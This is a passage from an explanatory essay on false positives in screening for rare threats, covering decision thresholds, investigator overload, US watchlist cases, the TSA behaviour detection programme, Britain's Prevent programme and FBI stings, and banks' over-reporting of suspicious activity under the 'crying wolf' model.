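The calculation assumes that the stages err independently, so that a harmless user wrongly flagged by the detector is no more likely than any other harmless user to be wrongly flagged by the reviewer. That is often untrue. A novelist who asks detailed questions about poisons may look suspicious to the software, and a reviewer who reads the same questions may well agree. If the reviewer wrongly kept half of the flagged harmless users instead of 1 percent, 500,000 of them would remain. It helps if the reviewer has different evidence, such as the novelist's list of published thrillers.

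Reviewers may also defer to the computer, in which case the review adds cost but removes almost no errors. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), by a National Research Council committee advising the US government, warns that staff, especially young and inexperienced ones, can easily play it safe by accepting the computer's result.

### How much suspicion is enough

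Software can rank people by how suspicious they look, but the National Research Council committee stressed that a person must choose the action threshold, the level of suspicion at which to intervene. It also stressed that the right threshold depends on what happens to the people above it. Keeping someone off an aircraft calls for more certainty than looking at a few more of their records.

The usual way to set the threshold is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a particular person is a plotter, F the cost of intervening against someone harmless, and M the cost of a miss. Intervening costs (1 − p) × F on average, and doing nothing costs p × M. Intervening is therefore better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

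p > F / (F + M)

If convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 50 percent probability of guilt. Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. This makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal and raises the threshold to about 91 percent. Bostrom's ratio of a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter implies a threshold of about 1 percent.

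The threshold can fall much further for catastrophes. Suppose investigating a harmless user costs $1,000, counting staff time and distress, and a missed plot costs $100 billion. The threshold is then about one in 100 million. Before screening, an ordinary user has a one in ten million chance of being a plotter, which is above the threshold, so the company should investigate all one billion of its users. If a miss costs $10 trillion, the threshold drops to one in ten billion. About one in a billion of the users cleared by the detector is a plotter, so the company should investigate even them. If M is large enough, no realistic amount of evidence that a user is harmless can bring that user below the threshold.

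The algebra is correct, so any objection to the result has to be about what goes into the formula. It assumes that intervening stops the plot, that each false positive does the same harm however many there are, and that there are enough staff. The National Research Council committee called the slogan "better safe than sorry" fallacious because avoiding one miss will almost certainly mean an enormous number of false positives. This alone does not refute the formula, which already counts each false positive and still allows a huge loss to outweigh a million of them. The committee's other point is stronger: a society that tolerates too much harm to innocent people no longer respects civil liberties. On this view, F grows with the number of people affected. Wrongly questioning one person may take up that person's afternoon, but questioning everybody also puts them all under constant suspicion.

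### When investigators run out of time

The assumption about staff may not hold even if the only goal is to stop plots. Suppose the company's investigators can properly check 10,000 people before the plots are ready. With a high threshold, the detector flags 60 plotters and 6,000 harmless users. The investigators check them all and find the 60 plotters, but miss another 40 whom the detector didn't flag.

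A manager worried about the 40 missed plotters lowers the threshold until the detector flags all 100, along with ten million harmless users. The investigators can now check only one flag in a thousand. If they choose at random, they will probably find no plotters. The whole system then misses about 100 plotters instead of 40, even though the detector misses none.

Investigators can avoid this by starting with the most suspicious cases, since lowering the threshold for a flag does not change which cases rank highest. But this may not work when cases arrive without a useful ranking, when the rules require staff to look at every flag, or when staff handle the extra work by checking each case less carefully. Better software can make the imbalance worse because, as Lei You (2026) points out in *Epistemic Throughput*, AI systems can now produce large numbers of candidates with little effort, while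 people can carefully check only a small fraction of them.

Staff may also stop believing the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of people running power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. He also mentions old security lore that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false ones.

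The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how authorities can miss a threat through lack of attention even when they already have a suspect. Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, describe the case in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006). The authorities knew before the attacks that two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had ties to al-Qaida. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego telephone directory. In late August 2001 the FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, classed it as routine and allowed 30 days to open a case. Jonas and Harper argue that pursuing false leads takes time away from leads like this one.

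### Searching for terrorists in data

Jonas and Harper argued against predictive data mining, in which software searches records about the whole population for patterns that might indicate a terrorist plot. They did not object to using software to trace a known suspect's contacts. Because the hijackers had shared addresses, telephone numbers and a credit card, Jonas and Harper thought investigators who started with al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar could have found others.

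One objection to predicting terrorist attacks is that software has nothing to learn from. Banks train fraud detectors on many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years and differ from one another. Software could look for unusual behaviour instead, but nearly everyone is unusual in some way, and terrorists could escape notice by behaving normally. Even a test with 99 percent accuracy, applied to 300 million Americans to find the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001, would flag about three million innocent people.

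Jonas and Harper's real example is harder to interpret. Shortly after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched for people with characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism. He listed the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous, and five of them were hijackers. They count this as a failure because more than 99 percent of the list was wrong, even though Asher already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated.

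About one in 240 people on Asher's list was a hijacker, compared with about one in 16 million in the population. With the same list in August 2001, investigators might have checked all 1,200 people and stopped the attacks. But Asher produced it with hindsight, so it is poor evidence that anyone could have made it before the attacks. It also left out 14 of the 19 hijackers and put well over a thousand other people under suspicion, partly because of their religion.

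The National Research Council committee reached similar conclusions two years later, calling the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. The committee said data mining could help decide where to send scarce investigators, but officials should never arrest or search anyone, or deny them their rights, based on its results alone.

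The committee explained why success against credit card fraud does not carry over to rare threats. Card companies have many confirmed frauds to learn from and can usually clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer. Adding more data about each person does not necessarily help, because the more characteristics software considers together (travel, purchases, calls, withdrawals), the more people have a combination that looks unusual.

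Today's AI models can read what people write and need fewer examples to recognise a dangerous request, so the shortage of past attacks to learn from matters less than it did in 2006. But the base rate of plotters has not changed, so a detector would still need an extremely low false positive rate for most of its alarms to be correct.

### When a flag leads only to a check

Defenders of data mining accept the arithmetic but think the critics misunderstand how people would use the results. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), Kim Taipale told a Senate committee that a 99.9 percent accurate detector looking for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people would flag about 300,000 harmless people. He thought this would be a serious objection only if the government relied on a single test and everyone the test flagged suffered for it.

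He proposed several stages, each using new evidence. For example, software might first search all frequent flyer accounts for those that several people share, then pick out any linked to a suspected terrorist, such as by a telephone number. Investigators would look more closely only at the accounts that remained. Any stage that leaves a higher proportion of real threats helps investigators use their time better, even if most of the remaining cases are still harmless.

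Taipale also argued that although past attacks are few, plotters may first do things that are common enough to study, such as committing identity theft, moving money, buying weapons or watching a target. He suggested following the connections of plotters caught at later stages to find those missed at an early stage.

Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, simulated a more realistic system than critics usually assume and found that both accuracy and privacy could be much better. A simulation can show that a design can work, but its results depend on how the simulated terrorists behave. Following connections between people also doesn't help against someone who works alone, which is a serious gap if one person can cause a catastrophe.

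In terms of the threshold formula, the defenders want to make F small. If a flag leads only to a cheap and harmless check, it can be sensible to check people who are almost certainly innocent. Chatham House (2019), a British research institute, similarly argued that well-regulated predictive AI could help states protect lives while respecting human rights better. This defence works only if several things are true:

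- The check is cheap enough to perform on everyone the detector flags. Half an hour for each of a million users is 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 280 people.
- It does little harm. Freezing an account while someone investigates is not harmless, and neither is adding a traveller to a watchlist that airlines will consult for years.
- It uses evidence that the detector did not have, and staff are free to disagree with the detector.
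- It can settle the question. Opening a suitcase shows whether there is a bomb inside, but there is no equally quick way to find out what somebody intends.

Airport baggage screening meets all four conditions fairly well. Screening people for what they might do usually fails the last one, and investigating those it flags is then expensive and can harm them. Taipale himself wanted flags to serve only as leads and not to trigger serious consequences automatically, and he said more research was needed to show whether the remaining drawbacks could be made acceptable.

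### Error rates that nobody can measure well

The example assumes the detector's error rates, but a real agency has to estimate them. The false positive rate is easier to estimate because investigators can check a sample of the people the detector flags, although the National Research Council committee noted that this takes a lot of work. Misses are much harder to count. In the example, the detector misses one plotter among the 999 million users it does not flag, so a sample of a few thousand of them would almost certainly contain no plotters. The agency often learns of a miss only when the person attacks.

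There are too few past plotters to test the detector well. Suppose it flags all ten plotters in a test. A detector that catches only 74 percent of plotters would still flag all ten about one time in 20, so the test cannot confidently distinguish it from one that catches 99 percent. The known plotters may also be unusually easy to find, since many are known only because somebody caught them.

The National Research Council committee considered ways to get more cases. Researchers can invent fictitious terrorists and hide them in the data, but this measures how well the detector finds the kind of terrorist they imagined. They can also count people with weaker links to terrorism as real cases, but a detector trained on those will flag more innocent people. Baggage screening is much easier to test because passengers often pack forbidden items by mistake and staff can plant more. Staff can also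 open a random sample of the bags that passed to estimate how many items the machine misses.

Unlike a disease, a plotter may also change in response to the test, so an error rate measured last year may no longer hold once plotters learn what the detector looks for. Taipale replies that avoiding detection is risky and can itself be noticeable. When British forces set up a roadblock against the Irish Republican Army, they often watched the smaller roads nearby for drivers trying to avoid it. This tactic depends on somebody being able to see the detour, so it works less well against a person who can test a copy of the detector at home to learn what triggers it, or move to a service that has no detector.

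## Innocent people treated as threats in counterterrorism

The harm from a false positive depends on what the authorities do to the person and how soon somebody notices the mistake. There is good evidence on both in counterterrorism, because some people wrongly flagged since 2001 have sued and official reviewers have examined several of the programmes involved.

### How a name reaches the watchlist

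The Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI runs, keeps the US government's main watchlist of known and suspected terrorists. An FBI agent or intelligence officer nominates someone by filling in a form. If the suspicion involves international terrorism, the nomination goes through the National Counterterrorism Center, which holds a larger database of intelligence on possible terrorists. The FBI handles purely domestic cases. Staff at the screening center then accept or reject the name, and no judge takes part.

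To nominate someone for the watchlist, an official needs reasonable suspicion, which means specific information that, together with sensible inferences, suggests the person is engaged in terrorism, preparing for it or helping with it. A hunch is not enough, but under the government's 2013 *Watchlisting Guidance*, which The Intercept published in 2014, officials did not need concrete facts.

The No Fly List is a subset of the main watchlist, for people whom officials consider a threat to aircraft, the United States or its facilities abroad, or capable of a violent attack. Its extra criteria concern how dangerous a person might be. The standard of evidence is still reasonable suspicion, although a ban on flying does far more harm than an extra bag search.

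The screening centre shares the main list with border officers, visa officials, local police and foreign governments. Someone on the list may lose a visa or spend hours in interviews at every border without learning why. In the lawsuit Elhady v. Kable, the government disclosed that the list held about 1.2 million people in 2017, including about 4,600 US citizens or permanent residents.

### The wrong boxes

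In November 2004 an FBI agent nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, for several watchlists. On the form, agents were supposed to tick the lists they did not want the person on. The agent instead ticked the ones he wanted her on, and so put her on the No Fly List by accident.

On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly home to Malaysia. She was in a wheelchair after surgery. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. An official then told her that her name was off the No Fly List, and she flew the next day. At the end of the month the State Department revoked her student visa, and in March she could not board a flight back to the United States.

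Ibrahim sued in 2006. The government would not say whether she had ever been on a list, arguing that the answer was a state secret. An appeals court twice revived her case after the trial judge threw out much of it. The agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in September 2013. At the trial that December, which Ibrahim could not attend because she had no visa, the government conceded that she was not a threat to national security. In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ordered the government to remove the error from all its records. He compared bad watchlist information to "a bad credit report that will never go away", since it spreads from one database to the next.

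The agent could have found the mistake in a minute by rereading the form. The correction took nine years because Ibrahim did not know what to dispute and the people who could have checked had no reason to. Some of her trouble might have happened anyway, since the agent did mean to put her on other lists. One case also cannot establish how common such errors are, but a 2009 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general gives a better indication. In a sample of FBI terrorism investigations, the audit found that the FBI had failed to nominate 15 percent of the subjects who should have been on the watchlist and had been late to remove people in 72 percent of the cases it had closed. Poor record-keeping was therefore producing both misses and false positives.

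### What the courts changed

Until 2014, travellers who complained about the No Fly List got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on it. Thirteen Americans whom airlines had refused to carry challenged this in Latif v. Holder. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the process violated their right to due process because they could not answer accusations without knowing what they were. She ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and give them reasons they could respond to.

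Since 2015 the government has told citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the No Fly List if they cannot board a flight and complain. It also gives them an unclassified summary of the reasons when it thinks this is safe. An appeals court accepted the new process in 2019. The change does not cover most foreigners or people who are only on the wider watchlist, so it would not have helped Ibrahim.

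FBI v. Fikre (2024) was about whether the government can end a lawsuit over the No Fly List by taking the plaintiff off it. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, Oregon, said FBI agents questioned him in Sudan, told him he was on the list and offered to remove him if he would inform on members of his mosque. He refused, and he said the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned him for 106 days. He sued in 2013. In 2016 the government took him off the list without explanation, promised not to relist him based on the information it then had, and asked the court to drop the case.

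The Supreme Court unanimously refused to dismiss the lawsuit. The government's promise did not rule out listing him again if he did the same things in future, such as attending a particular mosque, so the dispute was not over. The justices did not decide whether the original listing was lawful. The ruling matters because removing people from the list had been a convenient way for the government to avoid having a judge examine its reasons for listing them.

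### A miss and a longer list

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with explosives in his underwear. The device caught fire but did not explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him. Five weeks earlier his father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria that his son had come under the influence of extremists in Yemen. Officials entered Abdulmutallab in the National Counterterrorism Center's database, but did not think they had enough information to put him on the watchlist. The White House review found that the government had other clues about a plot from Yemen but had not connected them, and that the State Department did not at first realise he had a US visa because somebody had misspelled his name.

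The review mostly blamed poor analysis of information the government already had, but officials also made it easier to list people. The Washington Post reported in December 2010 that a single credible tip could be enough to list someone. According to the Associated Press, the No Fly List had roughly doubled in a year to about 21,000 names by early 2012.

A lower threshold for watchlisting would probably have caught Abdulmutallab, but it would also have listed many innocent people reported by mistaken or malicious relatives. Nobody published an estimate of how many. Officials have a reason to prefer wrongly listing someone to missing a bomber, because a missed bomber leads to congressional hearings within weeks, while a wrongly listed student leads, at worst, to a lawsuit that someone else will handle years later.

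### Looking for nervous passengers

The watchlist starts with information about a particular person, but the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, also tried to find terrorists among people it knew nothing about. Its behaviour detection officers watched queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, gave passengers points for each sign, and sent those with high scores for extra screening. They referred those with even higher scores to the police.

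The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the early results in 2010. Between 2004 and 2008, about two billion passengers passed through the airports involved. Officers sent about 152,000 of them for extra screening, which led to 1,083 arrests, or one for every 140 people stopped. The most common reason for arrest was immigration status, and GAO listed no arrests for terrorism. It also found that people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through these airports at least 23 times without attracting attention, although some may not have been doing anything suspicious on those days.

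GAO reviewed the programme again in *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013), by which time it had cost about $900 million. GAO examined four analyses that together covered more than 400 studies of lie detection, looked at two years of airport data and interviewed officers. The studies showed that people who try to spot liars from their behaviour do about as well as chance, or slightly better. Officers at some airports also sent passengers for extra screening far more often than officers at others, which suggested that a passenger's chance of being selected depended partly on the officer.

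The Department of Homeland Security's own study found that officers were nine times better than random selection at identifying "high-risk" passengers. GAO objected that the officers knew which passengers the researchers had chosen at random and could have treated them differently. The study also counted passengers as "high-risk" for things such as carrying forged documents or prohibited items, which most terrorists don't need to do. The department rejected GAO's advice to limit funding. In 2017 GAO found that the TSA still had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 behavioural signs it was using.

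This is a stronger criticism than the base-rate problem, because there was little evidence that the detector worked at all.

### The Prevent programme

Prevent, a British programme, is a harder case because people who are flagged are meant to be offered help. Schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies have a legal duty to look out for people who may be drawn into terrorism. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), specialist police assess each referral and pass those that seem to involve a risk of radicalisation to a local panel called Channel, which includes teachers, social workers and health staff. The panel can offer mentoring, religious guidance or help with education and work. People can refuse, and a referral does not create a criminal record.

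Referrals to the UK's anti-terror programme have reached a record. England and Wales had 10,293 in the year to September 2025, 39 percent more than in the previous twelve months, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. More than a third concerned children aged 11 to 15, and 393 concerned children of ten or younger. ASIS International reported that panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810, and that 56 percent of those adopted agreed to support. So about four in five referrals never reached a panel, and about one in ten ended with someone accepting help.

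Much of the recent rise in the adoption rate, to 18 percent, comes from a new way of counting. The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) explains that officials used to count a case as adopted when the person consented, and now count it when the panel decides. The old method gave an average of 9 percent. In the year to March 2025, 767 people are known to have consented, out of 8,778 referrals, which is again about 9 percent.

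Of the 6,999 referrals that were closed before reaching a panel that year, police passed 62 percent on to other services, such as schools, doctors or councils. Many of those people had real problems, though not ones that called for a counterterrorism programme, so it would be wrong to call all the closed cases false positives. An adopted case is not a proven threat either, since some panels adopt people only to find out more about them. Nobody knows how many people in either group would have become terrorists.

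### Three referrals before Southport

On 29 July 2024, Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, north-west England, and tried to kill eight other children and two adults. His school had referred him to Prevent three times. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), a review by the lawyer who was then the programme's interim commissioner, describes what happened.

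The first referral came in December 2019, when Rudakubana was 13. He had looked up American school shootings in class and had reportedly admitted taking a knife to his previous school ten times to stab someone. Six days later he went back to that school with a knife in his bag and hit a pupil with a hockey stick. He later told a police officer that he had planned to finish the pupil off with the knife. A team of police and MI5 staff recommended referring him to a Channel panel, but the case officer and a supervisor kept the case with the police. Officers visited him at home, found no extremist ideology, and closed the case in January 2020. The file does not show that they had received his school browsing history or the results of the search of his devices.

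The second referral, in early 2021, was about social media posts that mentioned the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi. Somebody misspelled Rudakubana's surname in the police database, and the supervisor could not find the earlier referral. In April 2021 a teacher reported that Rudakubana had searched for London Bridge, the site of two terrorist attacks, and was intensely interested in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Staff misspelled his name again, in a different way, but recognised him. The same case officer handled all three referrals and decided that the third raised no new concerns.

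Taken separately, the last two referrals describe a teenager with an interest in world affairs. Sending every such teenager to a panel would overwhelm it. The case for escalating Rudakubana rests on the first referral and on reading the others alongside it. The public inquiry agreed that police should have sent him to Channel, according to *The Southport Inquiry*, the home secretary Shabana Mahmood's statement to Parliament in April 2026. Police had turned him away because he had no fixed ideology, contrary to the guidance at the time. Staff had judged each referral separately, and his autism led them to focus on his vulnerability and neglect the danger he posed to others.

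A Channel panel might still not have stopped him. Anderson also examined the case of Ali Harbi Ali, whose school referred him to Prevent in 2014. Channel took on his case and arranged for him to see a mentor. Ali hid his beliefs at the first meeting, and nobody arranged the remaining meetings. In 2021 he murdered the member of Parliament David Amess. Anderson writes that even if staff had made no mistakes, there was no guarantee that they would have recognised how radicalised Ali was, or prevented a crime several years later.

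### What Prevent's critics and defenders want

Some critics of Prevent object in principle to asking teachers and doctors to report people who have committed no crime. United Nations bodies have called the programme discriminatory, and campaigners argue that it stigmatises Muslims and makes students afraid to discuss politics or religion. The police normally keep referral records for six years. According to FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over-reporting of referrals in colleges, review finds*, an independent commission on counterterrorism law criticised the high rate of unnecessary referrals. The commission said that young people with complex needs ended up in Prevent because no other system was available to help them, and it wanted the government to reconsider the statutory Prevent duty.

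Others think Prevent focuses on the wrong people. William Shawcross, who reviewed it for the government in 2023, blamed a "culture of timidity" about offending Muslims. According to The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism*, Islamist cases made up 80 percent of counterterrorism police investigations but only 22 percent of referrals. Shawcross also objected to referrals of people with mixed or unclear ideologies, which he thought had little to do with terrorism. If police had strictly excluded such cases, Rudakubana would have been outside the programme.

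Anderson finds the charge of discrimination hard to reconcile with the figures. Islamist concerns accounted for 13 percent of referrals in 2023–24, twice the Muslim share of the population but well below the Islamist share of terrorist attacks between 2018 and 2023, which was 67 percent. He also cites a 2020 survey in which 56 percent of British Muslims had never heard of Prevent, and 80 percent gave it full or qualified support after hearing a neutral description. But people who support the programme as described may still distrust how officials apply it, and Anderson accepts that mistrust can damage the programme whether or not it is justified.

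The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found evidence that Prevent helps the people who receive support. It could not reach the usual verdict on value for money because it is hard to prove that the programme reduces terrorism. Prevent Watch (2026), which campaigns against the programme, overstated this conclusion by announcing that the auditors had found no evidence that Prevent works. The auditors also found that panels were discussing more borderline cases, and that councils might therefore decide similar cases differently.

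Anderson recommended that Prevent stay open to people who are fascinated by extreme violence but have no clear ideology. He also wanted the government to explore connecting Prevent to a broader system for preventing violence, so that someone who did not fit one service would reach another. The Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, proposed that children first be assessed by local child protection teams that include counterterrorism police.

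In the Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026), the government accepted all of Anderson's recommendations. Police now need a senior officer's approval to close a repeat referral, and officials are testing ways to find people at risk online. In a separate pilot, nine councils followed up on about 50 people who seemed violent or preoccupied with mass violence but were not a terrorist concern, to make sure another service took them on.

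The rule on repeat referrals is well aimed because it concentrates attention on a small group of people who have caused concern more than once. The Home Office's *Key principles of Prevent* (2026) gives staff a broader and riskier message, that a needless referral is far better than a missed one. That is true of any single referral if it takes only an hour of a police officer's time. Across 10,000 referrals, however, each needless one leaves less time to obtain a browsing history or notice a misspelled name. In Rudakubana's case, the failures came after he had been referred.

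### Stings

The FBI sometimes sends an informant or undercover agent to offer a suspect the chance to take part in an attack, rather than waiting to see whether the suspect becomes a terrorist. The weapons are fake, and agents arrest the suspect at the last moment. These stings leave less doubt about whether the suspect was a false positive, because a jury can watch a video of the defendant trying to set off a bomb.

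Critics of sting operations argue that the informant may have created the crime. In 2009 the FBI arrested four men from Newburgh, New York, who had planted what they thought were bombs outside synagogues in the Bronx. An informant had proposed targets, supplied the fake weapons and offered James Cromitie, the supposed leader, $250,000. The judge, Colleen McMahon, sentenced the men to 25 years, the minimum the law allowed, but said that the government "came up with the crime, provided the means, and removed all relevant obstacles". She ordered the release of three of them in 2023 and of Cromitie in 2024.

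Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, in *Illusion of Justice* (2014), estimated that nearly 30 percent of federal terrorism convictions since September 2001 came from stings in which an informant played an active part in the plot. Some of the defendants were poor or had mental disabilities.

American law allows an entrapment defence, but it fails if the prosecution proves that the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime. Defenders of stings point to people such as Mohamed Osman Mohamud, a student who in 2010 tried to detonate a fake car bomb at a Christmas tree lighting in Portland. Undercover agents had told him he could serve his cause peacefully, including by prayer, but he chose the bomb. A jury rejected his entrapment claim. If the FBI had left him alone and he had later met a real bomb-maker, it would have been hard to forgive the agency.

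The dispute is about how likely that meeting was. A sting shows what somebody will do when given a weapon, a plan and an encouraging friend, and many more people would probably fail that test than would ever organise an attack themselves. The evidence against Cromitie is weak on this point because the money could explain what he did. The evidence against Mohamud is stronger because he turned down a chance to back out, but it still does not show that he would have found a bomb without the FBI.

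### People who were never flagged

Surveillance can also change the behavior of people in whom no official has taken an interest. In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much internet and telephone data the US National Security Agency was collecting. *Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, tested whether the news had made people afraid to read about terrorism. It tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaida and car bombs from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney chose the subjects from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

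Views of Wikipedia articles on more sensitive subjects had been rising before the disclosures. They then dropped abruptly, by about 20 to 30 percent depending on the measure, and continued to decline. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern, so a general decline in reading is an unlikely explanation.

Penney could not tell who had stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably increased interest in terrorism, so some of the fall in readership may have been a return to normal. But if fear explains any of the fall, nearly all the readers it kept away must have been harmless, since hardly anyone who looks up al-Qaida in an encyclopedia is a terrorist.

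Preventive policing may suffer if people stop helping the police. For *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing* (2010), Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq interviewed 300 Muslim Americans in New York City by telephone in 2009. People who thought the police made and carried out their policies fairly were more willing to report suspicious activity or help in other ways. Respondents' views about how dangerous terrorism was, or how well the police fought it, made little difference.

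These were survey answers, and people may act differently when the suspect is a relative. The interviews all took place at one time in one city, so they cannot prove that unfair treatment reduces cooperation. People who already trust the police may simply see police actions as fairer. Still, the kind of help the survey asked about is hard to replace. Abdulmutallab's father, for example, gave the clearest warning anybody had about him. The Home Office reports that total referrals to Prevent rose by 27 percent in the year to March 2025, while referrals from friends and family fell by 7 percent and those from the wider community fell by 25 percent.

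## Over-reporting and account closures in financial surveillance

Abdulmutallab's father chose to report his son, but American law requires banks to look for signs of crime among their customers and report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury that can fine banks that fail to do so. A bank's decision about who looks suspicious therefore depends partly on what it could lose by not reporting them. The risk of fines can also lead it to stop serving some customers.

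### From a new account to a police search

Suppose someone opens an account for a new restaurant. The bank checks the owner's identity, asks how much cash the business expects to take, and gives the customer a risk rating. The rating often determines how soon staff recheck the answers.

From then on, the bank must send FinCEN a currency transaction report whenever the restaurant deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whatever the reason. Some criminals avoid these reports by splitting large sums into smaller deposits, known as smurfing, so banks also use software to detect unusual patterns. If the restaurant deposits $9,500 three times in a week, a simple rule may raise an alarm, although the money may have come from three busy evenings.

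A bank analyst then looks at the account, may ask the owner about the cash, and either dismisses the alarm or files a suspicious activity report. The bank must file within 30 days of detecting the suspicious facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and banking regulators issue new FAQs on suspicious activity reports*. The bank must not tell the owner about the report.

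Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier (FinCEN, 2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search.

### The boy who cried wolf

A bank may have to pay millions of dollars if it fails to report a money launderer, but only the cost of the paperwork if it reports an innocent restaurant owner. This encourages defensive reporting, in which banks report weakly suspicious cases mainly to avoid blame or penalties for missing a real criminal.

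Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built a mathematical model of the problem. It has a bank, which sees transactions, and a government, which decides what to investigate. It rests on five assumptions:

- A report is little more than a flag, because the bank cannot fit everything it knows about a customer into a short form.
- The government fines the bank for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one.
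- The bank is never certain, so any transaction might be laundering.
- The bank bears the cost of both monitoring transactions and reporting them.
- Nobody can check later how suspicious a transaction looked at the time.

In simplified form, the bank files a report when the fine it expects to avoid is larger than the cost of filing:

chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of filing

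Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 transactions are laundering, and its monitoring classifies 90 percent of transactions correctly. It marks 90 of the laundering transactions as suspicious, along with 990 innocent ones. A transaction that looks suspicious therefore has a 1 in 12 chance of being laundering, while one that looks normal has a 1 in 892 chance. If filing a report costs $100, and the government would discover one in ten unreported cases, the bank's best choice depends on the fine:

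| Fine for a missed report | What the bank reports | Number of reports | Share that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $12,000 | Nothing | 0 | – |
| $12,000 to $892,000 | Whatever looks suspicious | 1,080 | 1 in 12 |
| Above $892,000 | Everything | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

With the highest fines, the government gets about nine times as many reports, but they are no more informative than transactions picked at random.

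The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 for very high penalties to deter crime. Takáts replies that banks in his model are informants, not criminals, so a harsher penalty distorts what they tell the government instead of preventing a crime. He suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report to discourage needless ones.

His most surprising result is that fines should be lower when the crime is more harmful. The government will investigate a more harmful crime harder and find more of the cases that banks did not report, so banks will fear any given fine more. If the government in the example discovered half of unreported cases instead of a tenth, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine passed about $178,000. By this reasoning, Congress was wrong to raise fines in response to the September 11 attacks.

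Takáts found some support for the model in American data. Fines rose in the decade before he wrote, and AmSouth Bank paid $50 million for failing to file reports. Banks filed more reports, but money laundering prosecutions fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. This fits the model but does not prove it, because other things were changing too. For instance, the FBI took hundreds of agents off drug investigations after 2001, which could have reduced prosecutions for laundering drug money whatever the banks did.

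Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks does not always make reports worse. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, studied what banks reported before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The data came from the Bank of Italy and the Italian anti-money-laundering authority, both of which have an interest in finding that supervision works.

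The two results are compatible because a fine only makes missing a launderer more expensive, while a bank can also learn from an inspection how to monitor better. If the bank in the example classified 95 percent of transactions correctly instead of 90 percent, it would catch five more launderers and report half as many innocent transactions.

### How many reports lead anywhere

Most money-laundering alarms never become reports. In *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, Jensen, who worked at a Danish bank, and Iosifidis (2023) cite another source's figure that over 98 percent of alarms can be false positives. A dismissed alarm takes up a bank analyst's time, but the customer usually never hears about it.

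Nobody knows the false positive rate of the reports themselves, because investigators look into only a small share of them and the rest could be about criminals or innocent customers. Banks also get little feedback, so they can't easily learn which suspicions were right. GAO, the congressional auditor, criticised this lack of feedback in 2019.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed a group of its members in 2018 and found that police and prosecutors had followed up on only a small percentage of their suspicious activity reports. The banks that answered pay for the system and want it to be cheaper. They could also count only the follow-ups they knew about, such as a subpoena or a phone call, and an investigator who finds everything she needs in the report has no reason to contact the bank.

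FinCEN's annual review counts the suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 that named people under investigation in five FBI programmes, covering financial crime, drugs, corruption, organised crime and international terrorism. These counts add up to about 20,000, or 0.4 percent of the reports filed that year. Only 636 reports, about one in 7,500, named the subject of an international terrorism investigation. The useful share is probably higher than these figures suggest, because other agencies also use the reports and some may matter in future investigations, but the base rate is clearly low.

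The reports look more useful when measured by the share of investigations linked to them. About 15 percent of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations had a link to a suspicious activity or currency transaction report, as did 39 percent of its active investigations into complex financial crime.

### Reports as an archive

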